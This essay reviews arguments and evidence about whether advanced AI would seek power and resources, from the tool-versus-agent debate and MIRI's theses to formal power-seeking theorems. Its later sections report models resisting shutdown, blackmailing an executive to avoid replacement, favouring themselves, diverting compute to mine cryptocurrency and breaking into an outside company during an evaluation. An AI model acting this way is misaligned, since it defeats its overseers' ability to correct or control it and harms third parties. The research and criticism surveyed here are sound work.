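A calculation that Cunningham and colleagues call back-of-the-envelope suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appear to be getting stronger. Because the calculation is rough, it is better evidence about the present than about how close the threshold is.

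They also distinguish broad capabilities from narrow ones. AI systems might become very good at optimising the benchmarks of AI research while improving much less at other work people would pay for. Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition of intelligence covers many domains, so in their argument a machine that gets better at designing AI also gets better at manufacturing, persuasion and strategy. If the loop mainly improves narrow skills, a laboratory could have something like an intelligence explosion on its own benchmarks while its machines were still far from superior enough to leave people unable to bargain.

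## Criticism of the agent assumption, and the restatements of 2013

The earlier papers describe a machine that has goals and acts to achieve them. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky objected that the Institute had assumed this without arguing for it. Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had studied the Institute because people kept asking GiveWell about it, and he decided not to recommend it. Muehlhauser, who read a draft, thought each complaint was either correct or one the Institute had not yet answered clearly in writing. He put the objection about goals in the second group.

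### A machine that shows its answer and stops

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he does. It scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. If he dislikes the route, he can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal that tricking him would serve. One could fit a utility function to its behaviour, as to any behaviour, but the program as a whole does not act to maximise anything.

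Karnofsky called such a program a *tool* and contrasted it with an *agent*. Both begin with the same calculation,

$$a^*=\arg\max_a S(a\mid D)$$

where $D$ is the data the program already has, $S(a\mid D)$ is the score it predicts for action $a$, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest score. An agent then carries out $a^*$. A tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. The two can be equally good at finding $a^*$, so in principle the tool gives up none of the agent's intelligence.

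The AI drives need not arise in an AI that is a tool rather than an agent. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it would then win fewer games. A chess tool finds a good move, prints it and stops. It isn't programmed to bring about a win, so it has no reason to resist being switched off.

Karnofsky pointed out that Omohundro's 2008 paper defines an artificial intelligence as a system that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". Such systems may well have the drives, but the definition does not settle whether people would build them. He found the same assumption in Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, which cites another paper in its only remark about machines that just answer questions. He read that paper as treating such a machine as an agent trapped in a box, whereas his tool would have no reason to leave the box.

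Karnofsky had already heard three replies from the Institute's supporters. Some said that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, which would inevitably produce an agent. Karnofsky thought a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. Others said that a tool would have to act to collect data. He answered that it could treat its data as fixed and report what further information would be useful and why. The last reply was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before rival teams did. Karnofsky accepted that this could happen, but thought that a programmer reckless enough to do it would be unlikely to slow down to apply the Institute's theory of Friendly AI. He thought the appropriate precaution would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

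Karnofsky also thought that tools would let people experiment. He estimated that if the Institute designed a Friendly agent, had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check it, and switched it on, the chance of a disastrous outcome would be above 90%. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can correct them along the way, but admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know in advance that all those people would miss something, given that human values are complicated but not infinitely so. That is a fair question about the number, but there is still reason to test a design before relying on it.

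### Choosing what to tell the user

Yudkowsky replied later in 2012, with help from Muehlhauser and Shulman. He mainly argued that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a program. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a loop that tries every possible action and reports the best, but no computer could do that for problems in general. Even for the Rubik's Cube, researchers needed about fifteen years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another fifteen to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. A machine that outdid people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, which is much harder than scoring a list of routes.

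The display is also harder than it looks. Deep Blue's reason for a move is a search tree with billions of branches. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence that would make a cancer-curing protein, its users might have to take it on faith. A program that makes complicated plans therefore needs a rule for choosing what to show people. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine outputs a prediction that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and ends the disease at no cost.

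Whether a tool would mislead its users depends on how it chooses what to tell them. Suppose a plan is worth 100 if the user adopts it, and an honest summary has a 60% chance of persuading her, while a misleading one has a 90% chance. A program that chooses the summary with the higher expected value, 90 rather than 60, will mislead her. A program that always prints the plan's cost, duration and ten largest side effects makes no such comparison. Karnofsky's claim holds for programs with a fixed format like this, which is enough for a road map. Yudkowsky's worry applies once plans become so complicated that the program has to choose its explanation based on how it will affect the reader.

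A tool's advice can also include acquiring resources. If someone asks for the plan that wins the most chess games over the next century, the highest-scoring plan may well involve buying up computers and guarding their power supply. The tool has no drive to do any of this, but a person who followed the plan would do what Omohundro's robot would have done. This danger is greatest when people act on plans they don't understand, because an accurate summary should reveal that a plan requires half the world's electricity.

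Karnofsky and Yudkowsky then argued about whether people could understand such a machine's reasoning. Karnofsky thought that engineers had often built good displays for programs that work nothing like a human mind. Yudkowsky said that the algorithm that won Netflix's contest to predict film ratings, a blend of 107 algorithms, would have reasons much harder to follow than those of Google Maps. Today's language models are closer to the Netflix algorithm. Researchers understand only part of what happens inside them, and the reasons a model gives for an answer may differ from the process that produced it.

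Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally works by making suggestions. A car's computer adjusts the fuel mix without the driver's input, and trading programs buy and sell faster than anyone could approve the orders. In his view, software waits for human advice only when the advice is worth the delay.

### From chatbots to agents

General-purpose AI first arrived in something like tool form. The chatbots that became popular in 2022 and 2023 could explain tax rules and find mistakes in programs, and they did nothing between questions. Karnofsky had thought that machines could have broad abilities without a driving goal, but the Institute's papers gave readers little reason to expect such machines.

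Developers needed little extra software to turn these models into agents. The model writes a command, an ordinary program runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which writes the next command. Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate calculating from acting, but this also makes it easy to add the acting later. The incentive to add it is strong because it saves time. For example, a coding task of 200 five-second commands would take an agent about 17 minutes alone, but more than three and a half hours if a person spent a minute checking each command.

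By 2026 companies had deployed agents widely, and their own researchers were spending heavily on them. Karnofsky's view that the tool should be "our default picture" of advanced AI has therefore not held up well as a forecast. The reply about a race has held up better, though much of the race has been for customers. Many agents still ask permission before running a risky command, so a system's settings may determine whether it is closer to a tool or to an agent.

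But the drives argument requires more than the ability to act. Karnofsky's "agent" both carries out actions and maximises some quantity, and a system may do one without the other. An agent that books a flight acts on the world, but if booking the flight is its only goal, it has no reason to protect itself or gather resources afterwards. In METR's tests, OpenAI's o3 pursued a high score in a way its users would not have wanted, which is some evidence of goal-seeking within a single task. A lasting goal about the whole world would go much further. Training on longer tasks could move models towards such a goal, because planning far ahead and getting round obstacles help with those tasks.

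### Five theses

MIRI, as the Institute was now called, published a compact version of its case in May 2013. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), which Yudkowsky wrote, begins by saying that the organisation worried less about bad people building AI than about the fact that nobody knew how to build a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences. The theses are:

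1. *Intelligence explosion*: a sufficiently smart AI can quickly reinvest what it gains, for example by improving its algorithms or by buying or stealing server time, and will reach a very high level of intelligence before it runs out of such steps.
2. *Orthogonality*: the possible minds include powerful, rational agents with almost any set of preferences.
3. *Convergent instrumental goals*: most utility functions lead to some of the same instrumental goals, such as getting matter and energy.
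4. *Complexity of value*: even an idealised version of human preferences takes a great deal of information to describe.
5. *Fragility of value*: getting a goal system 90% right does not secure 90% of the value.

For orthogonality and convergent goals, Yudkowsky refers readers to a 2012 paper by Bostrom that pairs the two.

The extinction argument depends on the thesis about convergent goals, which explains why a machine would have a use for the atoms in our bodies. It also requires that the machine's goal leave people out and that people be unable to stop the machine. An intelligence explosion is one way for a machine to become that powerful, but it isn't necessary, since people could also lose control to machines that had improved slowly. Complexity of value makes it unlikely that an arbitrary goal would include human welfare.

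The orthogonality thesis matters less to the case for catastrophic risk than its prominence suggests. It is a reply to people who think that a very intelligent machine would have to be kind, but it covers only which minds are possible, not how likely they are. Expecting a dangerous mind also requires a view about what engineers are likely to build. Yudkowsky himself notes that the thesis applies equally to good goals, so an AI that loved us and would not want to break us apart for atoms is also possible.

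The argument that AI could cause extinction doesn't need the thesis that value is fragile. Yudkowsky compares value to his phone number, where dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to him. But in his example of a future without boredom, someone is still alive to replay the same experience. The thesis matters for carefully chosen goals that are slightly wrong, and for futures that are nearly worthless but not empty.

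The five theses don't include the claim that the AIs people build will be agents with utility functions. The orthogonality thesis implies that such agents are possible, and the thesis about convergent goals assumes a utility function. The omission is surprising because MIRI published the list a year after Karnofsky's essay. The theses also don't specify how much a machine would gain from additional resources, or whether it would risk a fight to get them. Karnofsky had doubted that even a very powerful AI would always attack. He observed that people are vastly more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to get rid of them in many places, but haven't managed it and might well prefer a deal if mosquitoes could make one.

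In his 2016 exchange with Caplan on Econlib, Yudkowsky presented a similar list and asked which statements Caplan denied. By then the item on orthogonality also included the claim that moral internalism is false, and the item on instrumental convergence described leaving people alive as an opportunity cost to a paperclip maximiser. Caplan found most of the first item too full of jargon to say whether he agreed. His complaint has some merit, because Dung's argument shows that one can accept that intelligent machines might have terrible goals without taking a side on moral internalism. Combining these claims in one item makes it hard to tell which of them a critic rejects.

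### What the lemmas add

The theses describe a danger, and the two lemmas concern what it would take to avoid it. One lemma is about *indirect normativity*, Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure, such as value extrapolation, instead of a list of good ideas. According to this lemma, an AI given a list will produce a bad outcome, however appealing the items sound. If two teams both got the procedure right, it might not matter much if one team's researchers were 20% kinder, because both AIs would work out roughly the same answer. Karnofsky could reply that this still requires getting a complicated theory right without experiments.

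The *large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness* is the claim that a safe AI is possible but takes considerably more work than an unsafe one. Much of the extra work is in keeping the goal intact through what Yudkowsky imagines as a billion successive self-modifications. If each modification has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of corrupting the goal, and nothing ever repairs the damage, the goal survives with probability

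$$(1-\varepsilon)^{10^9}\approx e^{-10^9\varepsilon}$$

If an AI modifies itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-billion chance of error each time, its chance of making no errors is only 37%. To raise that to 99%, the chance of error each time must be about one in a hundred billion. An AI that could detect and reverse its errors would not need to be this reliable. Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently smart AI to modify itself carefully, but he worries that an intelligence explosion might begin with a cruder AI, such as one that rewrites itself by genetic algorithms and loses track of its original goal in the process.

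Yudkowsky concludes from this that researchers should begin the basic work early, because they could not yet say how to solve these problems even with infinite computing power. He also concludes that a Friendly AI project must have some advantage over less careful ones, since it has more to do before it can finish. Hanson's worry about a team strong enough to stop all the others applies here too. The advantage would help only if the team had solved the right problem.

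### A survey of responses

By then, the arguments for danger and the proposed remedies were scattered across a large literature. The journal article *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) brought them together. Kaj Sotala was a former MIRI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy worked at the University of Louisville. MIRI had first released the survey as a 60-page technical report with more than 250 references because it was too long for a journal.

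Sotala and Yampolskiy use "catastrophic" for serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, including extinction and lesser disasters. They first argue that as machines take over more tasks, their owners have reason to give them more independence, so AIs would gain influence even without an intelligence explosion. The AIs might then become powerful quickly by using spare hardware, thinking faster or improving themselves. To explain how powerful AIs could cause harm, they cite Omohundro and Bostrom on the pursuit of resources, which could bring AIs into conflict with people even without ill will.

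They sort the proposed responses into societal action, external constraints on AIs, and internal design. Society might regulate AI research, bring AIs under its laws and economic institutions, enhance human abilities, or give up AI technology. External constraints, such as confining an AI to an isolated computer, limit what it can do regardless of its goals. Internal design is meant to produce an AI that isn't motivated to do harm, or one with deliberate weaknesses that people can use to control it.

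Sotala and Yampolskiy judge that many of the proposals have serious problems or would achieve little. They think regulation and human enhancement could reduce the risk somewhat. In the medium term, they see promise in confinement, question-answering machines and deliberate weaknesses in an AI's motivation. A cautious team could use any of these, but the measures would not stop a careless team elsewhere and might fail against a sufficiently intelligent AI. For AIs that act freely, they consider value learning the most reliable approach if researchers can make it work. AIs with human-like minds might be easier to build but less reliable. They regard formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a program, as important whichever approach developers choose.

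They also raised two objections to Karnofsky's tool. A machine with the goal of answering accurately might slant its answers so that its owners gave it more computing power, so the resource drive could appear even in a machine that only answers questions. That objection requires the tool to have a goal, but the second doesn't. They expected owners to turn successful question-answering machines into agents for the sake of speed, as financial firms had already done with trading programs, and this prediction now looks right.

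### What a unit of thought buys

Yudkowsky (2013) takes up the intelligence explosion again in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more a mind can do after it works on improving its own intellectual abilities, and how much the next round of investment adds. He presents these as open questions and argues that they matter for policy. The paper covers AI preferences only in a brief summary of the core theses near the beginning.

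The size of these returns affects the extinction argument because it affects how much power one AI can gain before anyone else catches up. Suppose two laboratories are four weeks apart. If their systems improve by 5% every four weeks, the leader is 5% ahead, and its AI would still have to bargain with people and rival machines. If the systems double in capability every week, the leader is ahead by a factor of $2^4=16$. The AI may have the same goal in both cases, but it is likely to be able to take what it wants without a serious fight only in the second. High returns would also leave people little time to notice and correct a mistake, and Karnofsky's preference for experiments depends on having that time.

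### From arguments to research problems

At the start of 2013 MIRI shifted its effort from strategy to technical research. It had decided to do little more to explain the risk, partly because the survey and a book by Bostrom were forthcoming. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records an October discussion between Karnofsky and MIRI's leaders. Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe a series of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook at first. Muehlhauser mentioned work on "probabilistic metamathematics" from a November 2012 workshop.

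The mathematics had a direct connection to the lemma about self-modification. Suppose an AI rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version will serve its goal. The new version will act when it has proved that an action is good, so the old version must establish that the new one's proofs can be trusted. If both use the same formal system $T$, the old version must trust $T$ while reasoning inside $T$. Löb's theorem, from 1955, creates a difficulty:

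$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\ \text{then } T\vdash\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ is any statement, $\Box\varphi$ means that $T$ can prove $\varphi$, and $\vdash$ means "proves". If $T$ can prove that $\varphi$ is true whenever $T$ can prove $\varphi$, then $T$ can prove $\varphi$. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove false statements too. The AI could instead choose a successor that uses a weaker system, but after enough rewrites the system would be too weak for much reasoning. The probabilistic approach is meant to loosen the restriction by letting a system assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, with a tiny margin of error.

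This is a problem for an AI that requires proofs about its own successors. Developers instead improve language models by training new versions on data and then testing them. Karnofsky had warned of this sort of mismatch, comparing some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. MIRI could answer that basic research takes a long time, and that a problem unsolved even for an idealised machine is unlikely to be easy for a messier one.

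MIRI later used the premises to introduce its research. *Four Background Claims* (2015), which lists "Five Theses" as related reading, sets out to explain why MIRI's mission matters and why there is work to do on it today. Its first claim is that humans have a very general ability to solve problems and achieve goals, which MIRI calls intelligence.

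## Formal models and experiments on resource acquisition since 2014

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built the first mathematical model of the argument that an AI would take the resources people live on. Both worked with MIRI, and they wanted to know when an agent that doesn't care about people would leave them alone.

### A universe divided into regions

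Their universe consists of separate regions, and people live in one of them. Every region has a state, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions need resources, which can be energy, matter or a technology, and some actions produce them. The agent can collect resources in one region and spend them in another. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of the regions:

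$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i)$$

The agent knows the outcome of every plan and follows one with the highest total utility. It is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a *cheap lunch* if it returns all the resources it uses and adds some new ones. Building solar panels is an example, since the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. An agent indifferent to a region always takes resources from it if the region offers a cheap lunch and the proceeds would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. Another theorem, which matches the comparison behind the 2010 argument, covers an agent that cares a little about the people's region. The agent still takes some of the resources if the utility they would add elsewhere, $G$, is greater than the most that the state of that region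 could matter to it, $\Delta$.

The Bit Universe, a toy example, shows how little a weak concern for people helps. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, and can spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize the number of 1s, though it may give some regions more weight than others.

Suppose the people's region holds three 1s and the agent's own region holds three 0s. If the agent leaves people alone, it has to burn one of its own bits to change another, and it ends up with a single 1. If it burns the people's bits, it ends up with three. If each 1 in the people's region counts for a quarter as much as a 1 in the agent's own, sparing them is worth $1+0.75=1.75$, and burning them is still worth 3. The agent spares all three only if it gives them more weight than its own. But with a large weight, if people wanted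 one of their bits to stay 0, the agent would change it to a 1, so concern for a region protects the people in it only if the agent values roughly what they value.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades with people only while trade gets it more than force would. Critics had suggested that AIs would behave well to profit from trade. They had also suggested that resources are so plentiful that a powerful AI would have no reason to compete for ours, but the agent in the model can take resources elsewhere and ours as well. The Earth is safe from an indifferent agent only if stripping it uses more resources than it yields, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares find implausible. A square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre holds roughly ten times that in living matter.

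The theorems are easy to prove, as the two authors say, and the results depend almost entirely on the assumptions. The agent foresees the result of every action, so unlike Shulman's AIs, it never has to weigh the chance of losing a fight. Its utility depends only on the final outcome, so it doesn't mind the time a detour through the people's region takes. The resources must also be useful to it. In the Bit Universe, an agent whose own region is already full of 1s gains nothing by burning anyone's bits, though it has no reason to spare them either.

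### Counting the goals that favour staying on

The regions model describes what an agent with a given goal would do. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues asked how many of an agent's possible goals would lead to the same behaviour. They work with Markov decision processes, which consist of a finite number of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward over time. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

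A hypothetical robot can let its owner switch it off, or it can stay on and then settle permanently in either the kitchen or the garage. Someone who knows nothing about the robot's goal could assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes in six ways. Being off gets the highest reward in two of the six, so a patient robot stays on in the other four. With 99 rooms instead of two, being off would be best in only one case out of a hundred.

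The theorems generalise this count without assuming that every goal is equally likely. The rewards in any reward function can be reassigned among the states in many ways, and at least as many of these reassignments favour the action with more possibilities as favour the action with fewer. The main condition is a kind of symmetry, in which the larger set of possibilities includes a copy of the smaller set under different names.

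Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

$R$ is a reward function and $V^*_R$ is the most reward an agent could collect from state $s$ onward. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. If the robot can either stay put or move to one other room and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

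The general result about shutdown applies to an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent with $\gamma=0$ considers only the next state, so it has no reason to keep its options open. Even a patient agent may do better with less power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

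These results don't involve taking anything from people, since a robot can stay on without using anyone else's electricity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking would disempower others. They also note that designers try to choose good rewards, so counting how many possible goals lead to power-seeking doesn't predict how likely real systems are to seek power.

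*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates a further weakness of the count with an invented place called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state. Dreamland is a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Because Dreamland offers more possibilities than all the rooms together, most reassignments of rewards now favour going there. If this correctly predicts what an agent would do, engineers have an easy way to make AIs safe. If the prediction is wrong because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same, then the number of states doesn't explain why an agent would avoid being off. Either way, the result depends on how finely someone divides up the possible futures, and the right division depends on what the agent cares about.

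Alexander Turner later became more cautious than many people who cited the theorems. A footnote in the revised paper warns that it assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that this assumption is often false. Reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and a model rewarded for good code might end up wanting to write good code, wanting approval, or wanting nothing in particular. Turner has since said that the original paper makes this mistake badly, and he considers optimal policies a misleading picture of trained systems.

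Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed the requirement that agents act optimally. They showed that similar tendencies appear in any *retargetable* decision procedure, meaning one that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as its utility function. This covers many imperfect agents. The theorems count possible goals evenly, and it remains an open question whether training selects goals in even roughly that way.

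### Drawing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow examines Bostrom's 2014 claim that the default outcome of creating superintelligence is existential catastrophe. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence called Sia has desires and that nobody has designed them, so that we should treat them as a random draw. Gallow then asks whether we could predict anything about her choices.

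In Gallow's model, an agent called Sia has a number for how much she likes each way the world might turn out. We expect the same number for each world, and we think the actual number is as likely to be higher as it is to be lower by any given amount. Learning how much she likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes another. A world includes the events that lead to its outcome, so Sia can also care about how an outcome is reached. For example, she might want to calculate digits of pi and not want to interrupt the calculation to collect more computers.

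With only two actions available, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, whatever the actions are. Gallow finds three exceptions to this evenness in larger decisions:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. An action with many possible results has an expected utility that averages over all of them, so it is less often the best or the worst option.
- She tends to choose actions that allow more choices later. If she can take one of ten prizes on successive days, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will probably wait.
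- She tends to keep her desires. Suppose that with her present desires she could choose either of two prizes, while a change of desires would certainly lead her to the first. If all the relevant values come from the same distribution, keeping her desires gives her the better of two random draws instead of a single one, so she keeps them two times out of three.

Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival or resources. A preference for options that leave more choices later can even lead Sia to risk her life. Suppose she can either stop and live, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play than to stop, because playing leads to more possible futures. An action can also be more likely than each of its alternatives and still be unlikely overall, just as people asked to pick a number up to a billion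 favour round numbers but rarely pick any particular one.

These results depend heavily on the rule for drawing desires, which Gallow identified in an online discussion as the assumption to challenge. Under that rule, we can't infer how much Sia likes a world with a million and one paperclips from how much she likes a world with a million, so she has no steady use for more of anything. If we instead pick at random a quantity for an agent to increase, such as paperclips, proofs or copies of a genome, the agent will usually have a use for matter and energy. The Institute had this kind of goal in mind. Neither method describes how developers train an AI, so Gallow seems right to conclude that we need evidence about which desires AI systems will have.

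In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the older view. Tarsney also draws utility functions at random, but compares options where one gives an agent strictly greater abilities than the other. Suppose there are three outcomes. In a weak position, an agent can give whichever outcome it prefers a 40% chance, with 30% for each of the others. In a strong position, it can raise its favourite to 80%, with 10% for each of the others. Unless it likes all three outcomes equally, it prefers the strong position. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, it will accept any probability $p$ below 50% of ending up with nothing in order to reach the strong position, since $(1-p)\times 0.8$ is then greater than $0.4$.

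Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power can come close to giving an agent this kind of all-round advantage. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that the options in such choices cannot always be ranked by power without information about the agent's goals. The prediction that agents will seek power is more useful for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

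That proviso matters for extinction. An agent that uses up everything people live on opens some possibilities but can no longer bring about any future that contains people, whereas an agent that takes control and keeps people alive still can. Tarsney's results therefore give more support to the fear that AIs would take power from us than to the fear that they would kill us.

Goal preservation, the one item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirms, is also disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a superintelligence's goals could change while it remained rational, though the change would not necessarily favour us.

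### Language models facing shutdown

Researchers can now test some of these questions on working systems, and the first tests were questionnaires. According to the survey in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that models expressed more desire to avoid shutdown after more training on human feedback. A model's answers may have little to do with how it acts, so later researchers gave models tasks to carry out.

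In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade Research had models solve a series of simple maths problems on a computer where they could run commands. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down before the model could finish. Several leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown and carried on with the problems. The highest rate of interference was 97%, and *Existential Indifference* (2026) notes that the instructions in that setting explicitly told the model not to interfere.

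The rates varied greatly with the wording. Models interfered more when the prompt suggested that shutdown would be permanent, and less when they were clearly told to allow it. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which of two instructions mattered more. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because in Palisade's tests models obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions and one would expect it to carry more weight.

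A common explanation is that training rewards models for finishing tasks and getting round obstacles, and that they treat the shutdown as another obstacle. Omohundro's chess robot resists for the same kind of reason, although people often present this explanation as an alternative to self-preservation. The motives differ in how long they last, since a model whose only goal is to finish ten maths problems has no reason to stay on after the tenth.

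In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 models under a larger threat. Each model managed the email of an invented company. It learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. None of the models tried blackmail when nobody threatened to replace them and their goals didn't conflict with the company's.

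That comparison shows that the threat and the conflict mattered, but the scenario resembles a thriller, and the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. A model trained on human writing may have continued the story as a novelist would. The evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in under 7% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. This suggests that the model wasn't simply performing for its testers. However, a model can write that a story is real while continuing it as a story, and its statements about its situation are only a rough guide to how it represents that situation internally.

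Some newer tests try to avoid this problem. *Existential Indifference* describes a method from Migliarini and colleagues (2026) that asks a model to judge whether a company should replace its software. The model is the current software in some runs and the proposed replacement in others. The facts stay the same, so a model is favouring itself if it exaggerates the cost of switching when it would be replaced and dismisses the same cost when it would be the replacement. This measures biased judgement without a dramatic scenario, though a model could have picked up the bias from human office politics.

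Potter and colleagues (2026) report cases in which models act to preserve a different model. The argument from AI drives does not easily explain this, because it implies that an agent has reason to protect another system only if that system helps the agent achieve its goal. Imitation of human loyalty explains the behaviour more easily, but the behaviour could still be harmful if that is the cause.

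*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* tests whether adjusting a small model's internal activity can make it accept shutdown more often without changing its answers to other questions. The model chooses between KEEP and STOP in invented scenarios. According to the paper, choosing KEEP does not demonstrate a motive or intention to survive. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI scheming to studies from the 1960s and 1970s that seemed to show apes learning language, in which researchers relied on striking anecdotes, used weak controls and read human traits into their subjects. The comparison fits the blackmail story better than the role-swapping test, which includes a control.

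### Language models that take resources

Far fewer experiments have tested resource acquisition, although the extinction argument depends on it more. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami placed language-model agents in a simulated grid, where they used up energy and died when it ran out. The agents were not told to survive, and could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another. When energy was plentiful, they often shared it and reproduced. When it was very scarce, agents running the strongest models attacked others at rates above 80%. In another version, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure, and the share that obeyed fell from 100% to 33% when a deadly zone lay in the way.

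The agents' behavior appears to match the resource argument's predictions, including cooperation when it requires little sacrifice and violence when it brings a gain. It could also come from training, because a grid with energy, death and attacks is an obvious survival game, and the models were trained on text about many such games. The treasure result is more interesting because these agents abandoned their assigned task to stay alive. An agent that pursued survival only as a means to its task would have had no reason to do that.

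*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team at Alibaba and its partners, describes a less artificial case. While being trained, a coding agent called ROME diverted some of the computing power it was running on to mine cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks called for this. The team regarded it as a side effect of reinforcement learning with tools. The case is striking because computing power and money are useful for almost any goal, but one incident can't show whether the agent had a use for either, since an agent that tries many commands will sometimes hit on a profitable one by accident.

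The agents in the largest incident so far had a different motive. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded in an August 2026 report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. If that is correct, they harmed an outside company as a means to an unrelated goal, which is the part of the side-effect argument that critics had most often called science fiction. But the goal was narrow, and METR's account gives no sign that the agents wanted resources to keep. How much such an agent would take depends on whether more resources would keep improving its score.

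### The argument in 2025, and the reply to it

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares restated for general readers the argument that AI would cause human extinction. The argument no longer depends on an engineer foolishly telling an AI to make paperclips. Developers train modern AIs instead of writing out their goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for good behaviour will leave an AI with preferences that merely happened to accompany that behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy. People later invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

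They then consider why a superintelligence with such strange preferences might keep people around. It might need human labour, want to trade with people, enjoy having them as pets or just leave them alone. They reject each possibility because happy, free people are very unlikely to be the most efficient way to satisfy preferences that aren't about people. A machine that kept building factories and power plants could make the Earth too hot to live on without intending to harm anyone. They are making the 2010 argument again, with a better account of where the machine's goal comes from.

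Critics have found it easiest to attack the step from strange preferences to human extinction. In a review of the book, William MacAskill objected that an AI with imperfect goals need not want to disempower humanity. Thorstad makes the same point with an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. This AI is misaligned, but its preferences don't require anyone to die. For extinction to follow, the AI must care so little about people that it would sacrifice all of them for its other preferences.

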